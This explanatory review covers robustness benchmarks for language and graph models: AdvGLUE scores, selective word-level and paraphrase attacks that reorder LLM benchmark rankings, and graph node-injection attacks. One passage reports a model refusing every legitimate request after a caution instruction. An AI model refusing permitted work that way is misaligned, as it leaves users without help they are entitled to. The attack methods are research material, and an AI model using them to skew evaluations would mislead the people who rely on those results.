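The most recent AdvGLUE scores come from aiXamine, a testing platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. In 2025, Deniz and colleagues used 576 examples from AdvGLUE and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. Each prompt included an instruction that named the permitted answers, such as "The answer should be exactly 'yes' or 'no'". The platform extracted a label from each reply and compared it with the correct one.

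The table averages the five tasks in each test. The last column is aiXamine's combined score, the mean of the other two.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Chat | 76.8% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 55.8% | 65.7% |
| Grok 3 | 74.8% | 55.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 46.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.1% | 26.9% | 34.0% |

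The AdvGLUE column depends on very few examples. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 148 for SST-2, 148 for QNLI, 121 for MNLI, 81 for RTE and 78 for QQP, a total of 576. On QQP, one more correct answer raises a model's score by 1.3 points. Deepseek Chat, Gemini and Grok all scored 75.64% on that task, or 59 out of 78.

These 576 examples probably come from the small development set that AdvGLUE's designers published first. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those on the old leaderboard, which used the full test set.

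*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 121 models. Its main table gives only the combined score for AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 66.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 |
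| Claude 4.5 | 61.6 |

Nobody appears to have published an AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++ score for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest results are for models at least one generation old.

### Near-zero scores and the format of the reply

Some of aiXamine's lowest scores belong to *distilled* models, small models that learn from the output of a larger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Two distilled versions of Qwen2.5 had combined scores of 7.9%. The 14-billion-parameter version got none of the 148 SST-2 examples or 81 RTE examples right.

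In their 2026 paper, Deniz and colleagues call this a "robustness collapse" and report that the same kind of distillation cut another model's score from 56.9 to 2.6. They argue that a small model that copies fixed answers becomes overconfident, so slight changes to the input disrupt it. As evidence, they compared the original and distilled models' internal representations of 50 altered film reviews. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for models distilled by another method.

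Formatting is at least as plausible an explanation. SST-2 and RTE each have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half right. A score of zero suggests that the model's replies contained no answer the platform could read, perhaps because the model was cut off while still reasoning. The smaller distilled Qwen model also scored 14% on an aiXamine test of film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. That test also has two possible answers, but its designers didn't search for changes that fool a model.

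The internal comparison doesn't rule this out. Deniz and colleagues took the representations from the end of the prompt, where one model is about to answer and the other is about to start reasoning, so the representations would differ even if both models understood the review equally well. Testing the distilled models on unaltered GLUE examples with the same scoring would help settle the question, because a formatting problem would lower those scores too.

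### Why did the scores rise?

The best combined score rose from 67.2 to 77.2 between the two versions of aiXamine. The models may have improved, the attacks may be too old to work on them, or their training data may have included the test examples.

Improvement in the models is the most likely main cause. GPT-5 scored nine points higher than GPT-4o, and Grok 4 scored four points higher than Grok 3. Across all the models, the score also correlated at 0.75 with the score for handling unusual writing styles, which suggests that both partly measure general skill with short texts. But Claude 4.5 scored 1.1 points below Claude 3.5, even though its average over all of aiXamine's tests was 4.9 points higher. With only 576 AdvGLUE examples, a difference of less than about three points could be due to chance.

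The age of the attacks matters when interpreting the scores, even if it doesn't explain the recent rise. AdvGLUE's automatic examples are ones that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, while AdvGLUE++ targets chat models from 2023. All six models in the 2025 table scored 14 to 22 points lower on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE, which is consistent with newer attacks being harder to resist.

The results for separate tasks make this less convincing. On SST-2, the four largest services in that table all scored higher on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. On RTE, their scores fell from 88–91% to 43–48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.2%, close to GPT-4o's 46.7%. When models of such different ability all score near chance, the stored answers may be wrong. If the edits had changed the right answer in half of the examples, even a perfect model would score about 50%. Some of the gap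 between AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ may therefore come from invalid examples.

Models may also have scored higher because their training data included examples from AdvGLUE, all of which is now public. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, deliberately used 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts from AdvGLUE and PromptBench to train a model to undo such changes.

The models have probably not memorised the whole test, since GPT-4o got only 66% of the SST-2 examples and 50% of the MNLI examples right. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out. A model might match an altered sentence to the GLUE original and output the original's label, which would raise its score by a few points without making it more robust to new attacks.

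A good score on these tests also doesn't predict how a model handles other misleading inputs. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice news questions with planted errors. Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 answered 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. On aiXamine, their scores differ by little more than a point. The news test measures whether a model notices a false detail in the question, while AdvGLUE measures whether it handles odd wording.

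### Small edits can change a ranking

The wording of an ordinary benchmark can also favour one model over another. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that lower one chosen model's score without changing the others' scores. They edited the instruction and question text for 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but kept the four answer options the same.

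The main attack, BAE, uses BERT to suggest replacement words. The ordinary version stops when the chosen model gets the question wrong. The *selective* version also requires an edit to leave the other models' answers correct. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Attack | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Ordinary, aimed at Qwen2-7B | 52% | 60% | 51% |
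| Selective, aimed at Mistral-7B | 74% | 71% | 46% |

The ordinary attack on Qwen2-7B was enough to move it from first place to second, eight points behind Llama. The selective attack on Mistral lowered its accuracy by 13 points without reducing the accuracy of the other two models. In another test, a selective attack on Qwen2-7B cut its accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62% and overtook it.

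Dubrovsky and colleagues report even larger drops for some combinations, but several of those compare a score on college chemistry questions with a starting score on all subjects. The difference in subjects could explain much of the apparent drop.

These word-level attacks need access to the target model's internal probabilities. Dubrovsky and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the target's answers. They trained another language model to paraphrase questions so that the target would answer them incorrectly but other models would not. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, this lowered its accuracy from 81% to 71%, while Llama and Mistral lost much less. When they instead trained the paraphraser to help Qwen, Qwen's accuracy rose to 86% and Llama's fell from 64% to 48%.

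Someone who controls the wording of a benchmark could therefore favour a product without changing any of the answers. This can also happen by accident, as it probably did with AdvGLUE's selection of examples. A lead of a few points on one wording is weak evidence that a model is better. A tester can check whether the lead holds by asking each question in several independently written forms.

The study covers only small open models, and some of the edits may have changed the question's meaning, as BAE's edits to reviews often did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. This is less likely in the selective version, where an edit succeeds only if the other models still answer the edited question correctly.

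### Right once or right every time?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models answer easy questions reliably. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a starting question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout. 58% of the questions include a picture. For example, one asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

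Each model answered every question six times. *Single-try accuracy* is the share of all these answers that are correct. For the stricter *family score*, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random for each of the four questions are all correct. If a model answered question *j* correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

$$
\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}
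$$

A single wrong answer can sharply lower the family score. If a model answers three of the questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its family score is only 5/15, or 33%.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
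| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the family score. About half of the shortfall across all 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it answered inconsistently.

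The variants are not attacks, because nobody searched for changes that would make the tested model fail, there is no perturbation budget, and a variant may even have a different correct answer from the starting question. The 12 best models did about equally well on starting questions and variants, so rewording was not the main reason for their errors.

Kelly and colleagues still filtered their questions, keeping one only if at least one model on a small panel failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the questions harder than a random sample of easy ones. The filter is unlikely to favour particular models as strongly as AdvGLUE's selection does, because one failure by any panel model was enough to keep a question, and 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were finished.

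Visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models had family scores of 64% to 89% on families with pictures and 83% to 97% on those without, which are closer to AdvGLUE's tasks. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. These mistakes suggest that familiarity with a question can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

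The results don't show that people are more consistent than models. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the starting questions correctly, below the single-try accuracy of the five best models. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to answer the variants or repeat their answers.

### When "robustness" means refusing

"Adversarial robustness" now often means that a model resists harmful requests, or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or other data. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, include safety and fairness in their definition alongside accuracy. Benchmarks of this kind usually measure the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants. *COPEX* (2026) reports this rate for nine models that receive hostile text through connected tools and data. *SentryBench* (2026) also counts how often a model refuses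 legitimate requests. An instruction to be cautious lowered the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.7% to 0%, but the model then refused every legitimate request in that part of the test. A model that refuses everything can get an attack success rate of 0%, but it would score zero on AdvGLUE, where it must give the correct label for each text. The two kinds of score therefore can't be compared, and a model that does well on one may do poorly on the other. In the 2026 tests by Deniz and colleagues, Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 for resisting harmful requests and 61.6 on the AdvGLUE tests, while Gemini 3 scored 70.3 and 77.2.

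## How does the Graph Robustness Benchmark test graph models?

Robustness tests for faces and text alter one input at a time. In a graph, one false link can change the predictions for many nodes, so a tester also has to decide which nodes and links an attacker may change. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB; Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets these rules and provides datasets, attacks and a leaderboard. It covers *node classification*, such as predicting the subject of each paper in a citation graph.

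Before GRB, researchers could already use DeepRobust, a 2020 software library of attacks and defences for images and graphs. Its users choose their own data, budgets and test nodes, so two studies can run the same attack and still report figures that aren't comparable. GRB also has a code library, but it tests every method on its leaderboard with the same data and limits.

### Changing links or adding nodes

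A computer can store a graph *G* as two tables. The table *A* has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked. The table *F* has one row of numbers per node, its *features*, which might describe the words in a paper's title. The attacker replaces *G* with an altered graph *G′*, made up of *A′* and *F′*, so that the model *f* gets as few target nodes right as possible. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, a paper on graph attacks that shares four authors with GRB, give an objective equivalent to

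$$
\min_{G'}\ \big|\{\,i\in T : f(G')_i=y_i\,\}\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_A(A',A)+d_F(F',F)\le\Delta
$$

Here *T* is the set of target nodes, $y_i$ is the correct label of node *i*, and the vertical bars give the number of nodes that the model still classifies correctly. The functions $d_A$ and $d_F$ measure how much the attacker has changed the links and the features, and Δ is the perturbation budget. The model classifies all the target nodes on the same altered graph.

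In the *modification* scenario, the attacker changes the links and features of existing nodes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) illustrates this with a small graph in which a model predicts each node's colour. The attacker alters links and features to change the prediction for one node. GRB includes seven modification attacks. The simplest makes random changes, and three prepare their changes on a surrogate model. Only four can run on large graphs.

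In the *injection* scenario, the attacker leaves every existing node and link alone and adds new ones:

$$
A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & V\\ V^{\top} & A_I\end{bmatrix},\qquad F'=\begin{bmatrix}F\\ F_I\end{bmatrix}
$$

The original tables *A* and *F* do not change. *V* holds the links between old and new nodes, $A_I$ holds the links among the new nodes, and $F_I$ holds the new nodes' features. The budget limits the number of new nodes, the number of links each may have, and the range of their features.

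Injection is often the more realistic threat. Zou and colleagues point out that changing the citations of a published paper is hard, but anyone can publish a fake paper that cites it. THUDM's *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, the project's code repository at Tsinghua University, gives the example of a social network, where creating fake accounts is easier than breaking into real ones. The leaderboard results below all use injection.

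### The contest that GRB replaced

KDD Cup 2020, a contest run alongside a data-mining conference, was the first large public test of injection attacks. According to THUDM's *GIAAD*, the published version of the contest data, the organisers used a citation graph of 659,574 papers and 2,878,577 links. They released the subject labels of all papers except the 50,000 in the test set. Attackers could add up to 500 papers with up to 100 links each, and defenders submitted models meant to withstand these additions.

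Five hundred fake papers make up less than 0.1% of the graph, but they can have 50,000 links in total, enough to connect every test paper to one of them. An ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) averages information from a node's neighbours. Zou and colleagues report that most of the top attacks cut its accuracy from 68.37% to less than 35%.

The 12 best defences were much more robust. Their weighted average accuracy was 68.57% without an attack, and the best submitted attack lowered it by only 3.70 points. Part of this robustness came from filters that suited the contest. Many attackers used nearly all of their 100 links per paper, so some defenders discarded any paper with more than 90. Filtering was common, and *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*, by Pham, Pham and Dang, describes an entry that filtered and normalised the features before passing them to a GCN. When Zou and colleagues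 later tested their own attack on these defences, they gave each new paper at most 88 links to get past the filters. Their attack lowered the weighted accuracy by 8.08 points, more than twice as much as the best submitted attack.

The contest also had a more basic flaw. Defenders received the whole clean graph for training, including the 50,000 test papers and their links but not their labels. Because the attack came afterwards, a defender could have predicted all the test labels from the clean graph, stored them, and returned them whatever the attacker added. A defender could also have compared the two graphs and deleted everything new. Either method would have given a perfect defence in the contest but no protection in a service that has to classify papers it has never seen.

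### Unseen nodes and hidden methods

GRB uses an *inductive* setting, in which the defender trains without the test nodes and first sees them in the attacked graph. The real test nodes and the injected nodes are both new to the defender, so it can't identify the injected ones by newness alone. A social network faces a similar problem when it has to classify new users while someone is creating fake accounts.

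Zheng and colleagues also chose evasion over poisoning. The defender trains the model on clean data, such as accounts the network has already verified, and the attacker acts only after training. Comparisons also take less computation this way, because researchers can test one trained model against every attack.

GRB's attacks are black-box, which here means that attackers and defenders don't know each other's methods. This assumption is realistic and prevents defenders from tailoring a filter to a known attack. In Zou and colleagues' version of the setting, however, the attacker has the graph and the training labels, so it would count as gray-box in the narrower sense of the term. The attacker trains a surrogate model on this data and transfers the attack to the target model.

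The choice of surrogate can therefore affect the scores, just as it does with fixed sets of altered faces. Zou and colleagues' attack on the KDD Cup defences lowered the weighted accuracy by 8.08 points with a GCN as the surrogate, but by only 4.87 with GraphSAGE, another common graph model. They suggest that the GCN works best because most other graph models are variations on it. A model may look robust in GRB because it has little in common with a GCN, and an attacker who knew the defence might do far more damage.

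### Five graphs and three levels of difficulty

GRB uses five graphs, all adapted from earlier work.

| Dataset | Nodes | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 2,680 papers | 3.8 |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 papers | 2.6 |
| grb-flickr | 89,250 images | 10.1 |
| grb-reddit | 232,965 forum posts | 99.6 |
| grb-aminer | 659,574 papers | 8.7 |

The largest, grb-aminer, is the KDD Cup graph with a new division into training and test nodes. The features in the five graphs originally had different ranges, so a single limit on injected features would have been loose for one graph and tight for another. Zheng and colleagues therefore rescaled every feature *x*:

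$$
x_{\text{new}}=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)
$$

All values now lie between −1 and 1. An average value becomes 0, and a value one standard deviation above average becomes 0.5.

To choose test nodes, Zheng and colleagues ranked all nodes by degree (their number of links), set aside the lowest and highest 5%, and split the rest into three equal parts. From these parts they drew three test groups, each with about 10% of the graph's nodes. The groups are called "easy", "medium" and "hard" according to how difficult their nodes are to attack, and the easy group contains the nodes with the fewest links. A "full" test combines all three groups. The nodes outside the test groups are used for training (60% of the graph) and validation (10%).

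Nodes with few neighbours should be easier to attack because each neighbour matters more. If a model averages over neighbours, one injected neighbour makes up a third of the average for a node that had two neighbours, but only 1% for a node that had 99.

TDGIA, the attack that Zou and colleagues designed, exploits this directly. It scores how vulnerable a node *v* is by

$$
\lambda_v=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}}+\frac{0.1}{\deg(v)}
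$$

where deg(*v*) is the node's degree and *d* is the number of links allowed per injected node. The two terms reflect two common ways of weighting neighbours. With *d* = 100, a node with four links scores 0.07 and a node with 100 links scores 0.01, so the first is seven times as attractive a target.

The attack also somewhat favors nodes that the surrogate still classifies confidently. It links the new nodes to the highest-scoring targets, then adjusts the new nodes' features to lower the surrogate's confidence in its original predictions. Once the probability of a node's original label falls below about 2%, the attack shifts its effort to the other nodes. It then repeats these steps with the next batch of new nodes. In Zou and colleagues' tests, choosing the links this way almost doubled the damage.

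The table shows how TDGIA affects an undefended graph attention network (GAT) on the grb-aminer dataset. A GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Test nodes | No attack | TDGIA | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to attack | 59.88% | 42.40% | 17.48 |
| Medium | 68.41% | 62.47% | 5.94 |
| Hard to attack | 75.76% | 75.03% | 0.73 |

The attack lowers accuracy by more than 16 percentage points on papers with few links and hardly affects well-connected ones. Papers with few links are also harder to classify without an attack, so the drop in accuracy is a better measure of vulnerability than the accuracy under attack.

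Zheng and colleagues conclude that nodes with fewer links are more vulnerable, but their own results for grb-flickr don't fit this well. On average across the ten models on that leaderboard, the SPEIT attack, from the team that won the KDD Cup, lowered accuracy by 0.03 points on the "easy" nodes, which have fewer links, and by 3.22 on the "hard" ones. TDGIA slightly raised accuracy on the easy nodes and lowered it by 2.36 points on the hard ones. SPEIT lowered the accuracy of undefended GraphSAGE by 1.12 points on easy nodes and 10.79 on hard ones.

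One possible reason is that links between images on Flickr are a weaker clue to an image's class than citations are to a paper's subject. Even without an attack, the ten models' average accuracy on grb-flickr fell from 52.0% on nodes with few links to 45.9% on nodes with many, the opposite of the pattern in the citation graphs. The labels "easy" and "hard" describe a node's degree and don't reliably predict how much damage an attack will do.

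### How the weighted score works

Each model on the leaderboard has several results, one for each attack. Their plain average would let a model hide one disastrous result behind several good ones, so Zheng and colleagues sort the results from worst to best and give the worst ones more weight:

$$
s=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/j^2},\qquad s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n
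$$

The weights before scaling are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. TAGCN is a GCN variant that combines neighbours at several distances within each layer. The following results are for adversarially trained TAGCN on the full grb-aminer test.

| Position *i* | Test | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TDGIA | 57.24% | 67.1% |
| 2 | SPEIT | 63.77% | 16.8% |
| 3 | PGD | 66.32% | 7.5% |
| 4 | FGSM | 66.34% | 4.2% |
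| 5 | Random injection | 66.42% | 2.7% |
| 6 | No attack | 67.08% | 1.9% |

The plain average is 64.53 and the weighted score is 59.82. The one bad result under TDGIA counts for two thirds of the total.

The last row shows accuracy on the clean graph, without an attack. Because this is one of the six results, the weighted score combines robustness with ordinary accuracy. Leaving it out here would lower the score by only 0.14 points, but it can matter more for other models because the clean result doesn't always come last. GAT with adversarial training scored 67.93% without an attack and slightly more under three of the five attacks, so its clean result takes third place and a weight of 7.5%.

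The weighting can change the ranking considerably. R-GCN, a model designed to resist attacks, ranks fourth on the grb-aminer leaderboard by weighted score but would rank eighth of ten by plain average, behind a GAT with no defence. Its results are lower overall, but none is especially bad.

A weighted score still doesn't measure the worst case. TAGCN's weighted score is 2.58 points above its 57.24% accuracy under TDGIA, which is already an upper bound on its robust accuracy against a shared attack. The score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Adding a near-copy of TDGIA that gave the same 57.24% would lower TAGCN's score to 58.64, even though the copy revealed no new weakness. Adding a harmless attack could raise the score.

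Attacks also get a weighted score, but the order is reversed so that the most robust models count most. This discourages attacks that only break weak models. On grb-aminer, a lower score means a better attack.

| Attack | Weighted accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| TDGIA | 65.74% |
| SPEIT | 66.89% |
| Random injection | 67.34% |
| PGD | 67.37% |
| FGSM | 67.37% |
| No attack | 68.11% |

Injecting random nodes did as much harm as PGD and FGSM, two gradient-based attacks. PGD is a strong attack on images when the attacker has access to the model, but here the attacker had only a surrogate model, and PGD lost its advantage. A defence's position on the grb-aminer leaderboard therefore depends mostly on two attacks, TDGIA and SPEIT. Four of the eight researchers behind GRB also worked on TDGIA.

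### No model leads on every graph

Zheng and colleagues tested seven ordinary graph models with various defences. The table lists the three best weighted scores on each of the four larger datasets. "AT" means adversarial training and "LN" means layer normalisation, a simple rescaling step.

| Dataset | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| grb-citeseer | GAT + AT, 73.64 | R-GCN + AT, 71.59 | GraphSAGE + AT, 71.48 |
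| grb-flickr | R-GCN + AT, 47.91 | GAT + LN, 47.81 | GraphSAGE + LN, 47.25 |
| grb-reddit | GIN + LN, 96.09 | TAGCN + LN, 95.93 | TAGCN + AT, 94.14 |
| grb-aminer | GAT + AT, 67.73 | R-GCN + AT, 63.96 | SGCN + LN, 63.19 |

GIN, which weights a node's own features separately from its neighbours', ranks first on grb-reddit when combined with layer normalisation. The same combination ranks seventh on grb-aminer and eighth on grb-citeseer. These results support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should judge a model's robustness without considering the graph.

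The graphs also differ in how much an attack can achieve. Posts in grb-reddit have about 100 links on average, and even an undefended TAGCN has a weighted score of 92.64 there. On grb-flickr, some of the entries are probably not useful classifiers. APPNP with layer normalisation scored 42.30% or 42.31% under three different attacks, which suggests that it put nearly every image into one class regardless of the input, so attacks had little effect on its predictions.

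Zheng and colleagues found that, among models without a defence, GAT and GIN generally did best, while APPNP and SGCN, which pass information over many steps, were more sensitive to attacks. Zou and colleagues had argued in the same year that APPNP and SGCN should be more robust, because they draw on a wider area of the graph, where a small local change matters less. Drawing on a wider area may both dilute the effect of each injected node and let it reach more targets, and which effect is larger may depend on how many nodes the attacker adds. When Zou and colleagues injected 2,000 nodes instead of 500, the accuracy of both models fell below 10%.

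### Simple defences against dedicated ones

GRB includes three defences designed for graphs. R-GCN represents each node by a mean and a variance to account for uncertain information. GNNGuard reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes. GNN-SVD keeps only the main patterns in the table of links. Zheng and colleagues compared these with two general techniques that they adapted for graphs.

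*Layer normalisation* rescales the list of numbers *h* that describes a node:

$$
\text{LN}(h)=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta
$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in *h*, and the model learns γ and β during training. Suppose a node's description is (1, 2, 3) and an injected neighbour with extreme features changes it to (1, 2, 300). Before applying γ and β, layer normalisation turns the first list into about (−1.2, 0, 1.2) and the second into (−0.7, −0.7, 1.4). The attack still has an effect, but the huge value can't dominate the next layer. Several leading KDD Cup teams had already used this method.

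The other technique is adversarial training, here with changed links or injected nodes.

The evidence for adversarial training is stronger than the evidence for layer normalisation. On the easy nodes of grb-aminer, adversarial training raised GAT's accuracy under TDGIA from 42.40% to 59.54%, almost the same as without an attack. Layer normalisation raised it only to 43.93%. On grb-citeseer, the three best models all used adversarial training. The best model with layer normalisation scored 55.05, about the same as R-GCN on its own (54.95) and far below GAT with GNNGuard (67.08).

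On grb-citeseer, GAT with GNNGuard classified 67.08% of the papers correctly both without an attack and under each of the five attacks, so the injected papers seem to have had no influence on it. It ranks below the adversarially trained models because it is less accurate on clean data, where GAT with adversarial training reaches 73.88%. The reason for the lower rank matters little to an operator who expects constant attacks of this kind, but one who wants a guarantee of stability might prefer GNNGuard, provided that attackers can't disguise their nodes as similar to the targets.

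R-GCN was the only dedicated defence that could handle the large graphs. As Zheng and colleagues ran them, GNNGuard and GNN-SVD need the full table of links, which would have about 435 billion entries for grb-aminer. On that graph, SGCN with layer normalisation beat R-GCN by 0.4 points, but four other models with layer normalisation did worse than R-GCN. Layer normalisation improves many models with little extra computation, but these results don't show that it generally beats a defence designed for graphs.

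Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy less than it does for images and faces, where the typical loss is around eight points. GAT lost only 0.09 points on grb-aminer, though GraphSAGE lost 4.68 on grb-reddit. The losses may be smaller because injected nodes are easier to learn to ignore than changed pixels. The attacks used in training may also have been mild, in which case a stronger attack could still break these models.

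### How far to trust the rankings

GRB's error margins show how much the results varied when Zheng and colleagues repeated each attack ten times. Almost every clean accuracy has a margin of exactly zero, which indicates that they used the same trained model each time. The margins therefore don't show how much a score would change if someone retrained the model or drew different test nodes.

Scores can vary widely between repeated attacks. TAGCN with adversarial training has a weighted score of 59.82 with a margin of 3.38 points, and undefended GAT, one place below it, has 59.37 with a margin of 4.53. The 0.45-point gap between them is much smaller than either margin, so their order isn't meaningful. GAT with adversarial training leads the same table by almost four points with a margin of 0.03, so its first place is much more reliable for these attacks.

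The choice of test nodes matters more on the small graphs. Each difficulty group in grb-citeseer has about 319 papers, so a single paper changes the group's accuracy by 0.3 points. In the full test, the second and third models are only 0.11 points apart, which is a difference of about one paper.

The attacker's budget seems to affect the ranking less. Zheng and colleagues varied the share of changed links and injected nodes and found nearly the same ranking each time, so the leaderboard uses a single budget for each dataset.

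The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) paper acknowledges two gaps in the benchmark's coverage. GRB tests only node classification, although attackers can also target models that predict missing links, such as friend suggestions, or that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. In September 2021, THUDM added sample code for classifying whole graphs. GRB also assumes that all nodes are of one type, which rules out data such as a shop's records, where customers are linked to products.

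Zheng and colleagues designed the leaderboard to change over time. Anyone could submit an attack or a defence through an online form, and new attacks would automatically change the weights. But the project now looks dormant. The repository's latest news item is from November 2021, and the software activity record on ecosyste.ms' *Graph Robustness Benchmark* page dates the last code change to 6 November 2023. Anyone who cites a GRB ranking is most likely citing results for models and attacks from 2021.

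## Do graph robustness rankings hold under other protocols?

On the GRB leaderboard, an attacker adds nodes once to damage all the test nodes together, and the model is not retrained afterwards. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) instead attacked one node at a time by altering links between existing nodes, and also tested models retrained on the altered graph. They then varied details that most papers on graph attacks leave fixed, such as the choice of target nodes and the tuning of the attacked model, and several rankings changed.

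### One target node at a time

The benchmark compares six published attacks and a simple baseline that Ngo and colleagues designed. Nettack, one of the first graph attacks, tests possible link changes on a surrogate model and keeps the most damaging. FGA, PGD and PR-BCD use gradients to choose which links to change. SGA also uses gradients but looks only at a small part of the graph around the target. GOttack saves time by considering only links that fit certain connection patterns.

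The paper's summary mentions eight defences, but its tables cover nine. The six datasets are three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two networks of linked Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel) and OGB-Arxiv, a graph of 169,343 computer science papers.

For each model and dataset, the test works as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random, with 10% for training, 10% for tuning and 80% for testing. Repeat this five times.
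2. On each split, train the model with every combination of settings from a fixed list and keep the combination that is most accurate on the tuning nodes. Tune the surrogate in the same way.
3. Train the chosen model three times. After each training run, pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
4. For each of these nodes, let the attacker add or remove between one and five links. Run the trained model on the altered graph (evasion), then retrain it on that graph and run it again (poisoning). Restore the graph before attacking the next node.

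Each result is based on 750 attempts (50 nodes, three training runs and five splits), except on OGB-Arxiv, which has a single split. The score is the share of target nodes that the model misclassifies after the attack. Because the model classified all of them correctly beforehand, this share equals the attack success rate.

Ngo and colleagues trained models 453,461 times, and 78% of these runs were for tuning. The attacker has the training data but not the model, and doesn't know which defence the model uses, so the benchmark excludes attacks designed to beat a particular defence.

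Poisoning was usually somewhat more effective than evasion. With one changed link, Nettack's average success rate against undefended models on the citation graphs was about 28% in evasion and 32% in poisoning. The gain came from Cora and CiteSeer, while poisoning did slightly worse on PubMed.

### The usual 40 targets contain few well-connected nodes

Most papers choose target nodes as Nettack's designers did. They take 10 nodes on which the model is most confident, 10 on which it is least confident but still correct, and 20 at random. Confidence here means the *margin*, the gap between the model's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label:

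$$
M_v=g(v)_{y}-\max_{c\neq y} g(v)_c
$$

Here $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for label *c* on node *v*, and *y* is the correct label. In a citation graph most papers have only a few links, so 20 random nodes will include few well-connected ones. Ngo and colleagues instead chose 10 nodes each with the most links, the fewest links, the highest margin and the lowest margin, plus 10 at random.

The number of links matters a lot. The table shows how often Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD evasion attacks succeeded, averaged over four undefended models.

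| Links of the target node | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

For the 10 best-connected nodes in each test, the seven attacks succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time on the citation graphs, even in poisoning attacks on undefended models. Choosing targets partly by their number of links lowered attack success by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed. The largest drop, almost 27 points, was for PGD evasion attacks that changed three links against a GCN on PubMed.

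The mix of targets alone can do this. Suppose an attack fools a model on 30% of high-margin nodes, all low-margin nodes, 60% of random nodes, 10% of the best-connected nodes and 80% of the least connected. It then succeeds on 25 of the usual 40 targets, or 62.5%. The same attack on the same model succeeds on 28 of the new 50 targets, or 56%.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that the usual selection overstates how fragile graph models are. They are right about well-connected nodes, such as large accounts in a payment network. But the new 50 nodes are not typical either, because a fifth of them are the best-connected in the test set. Estimating the risk for an ordinary node would require a random sample. Separate rates for each group are also more informative than the average from either selection.

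The budget also contributes to the pattern. An attacker who may change five links can replace all the neighbours of a paper with five citations, but only a tenth of those of a paper with 50. If the budget grew with a node's number of links, well-connected nodes might lose much of their advantage.

### Tuning can help or hurt

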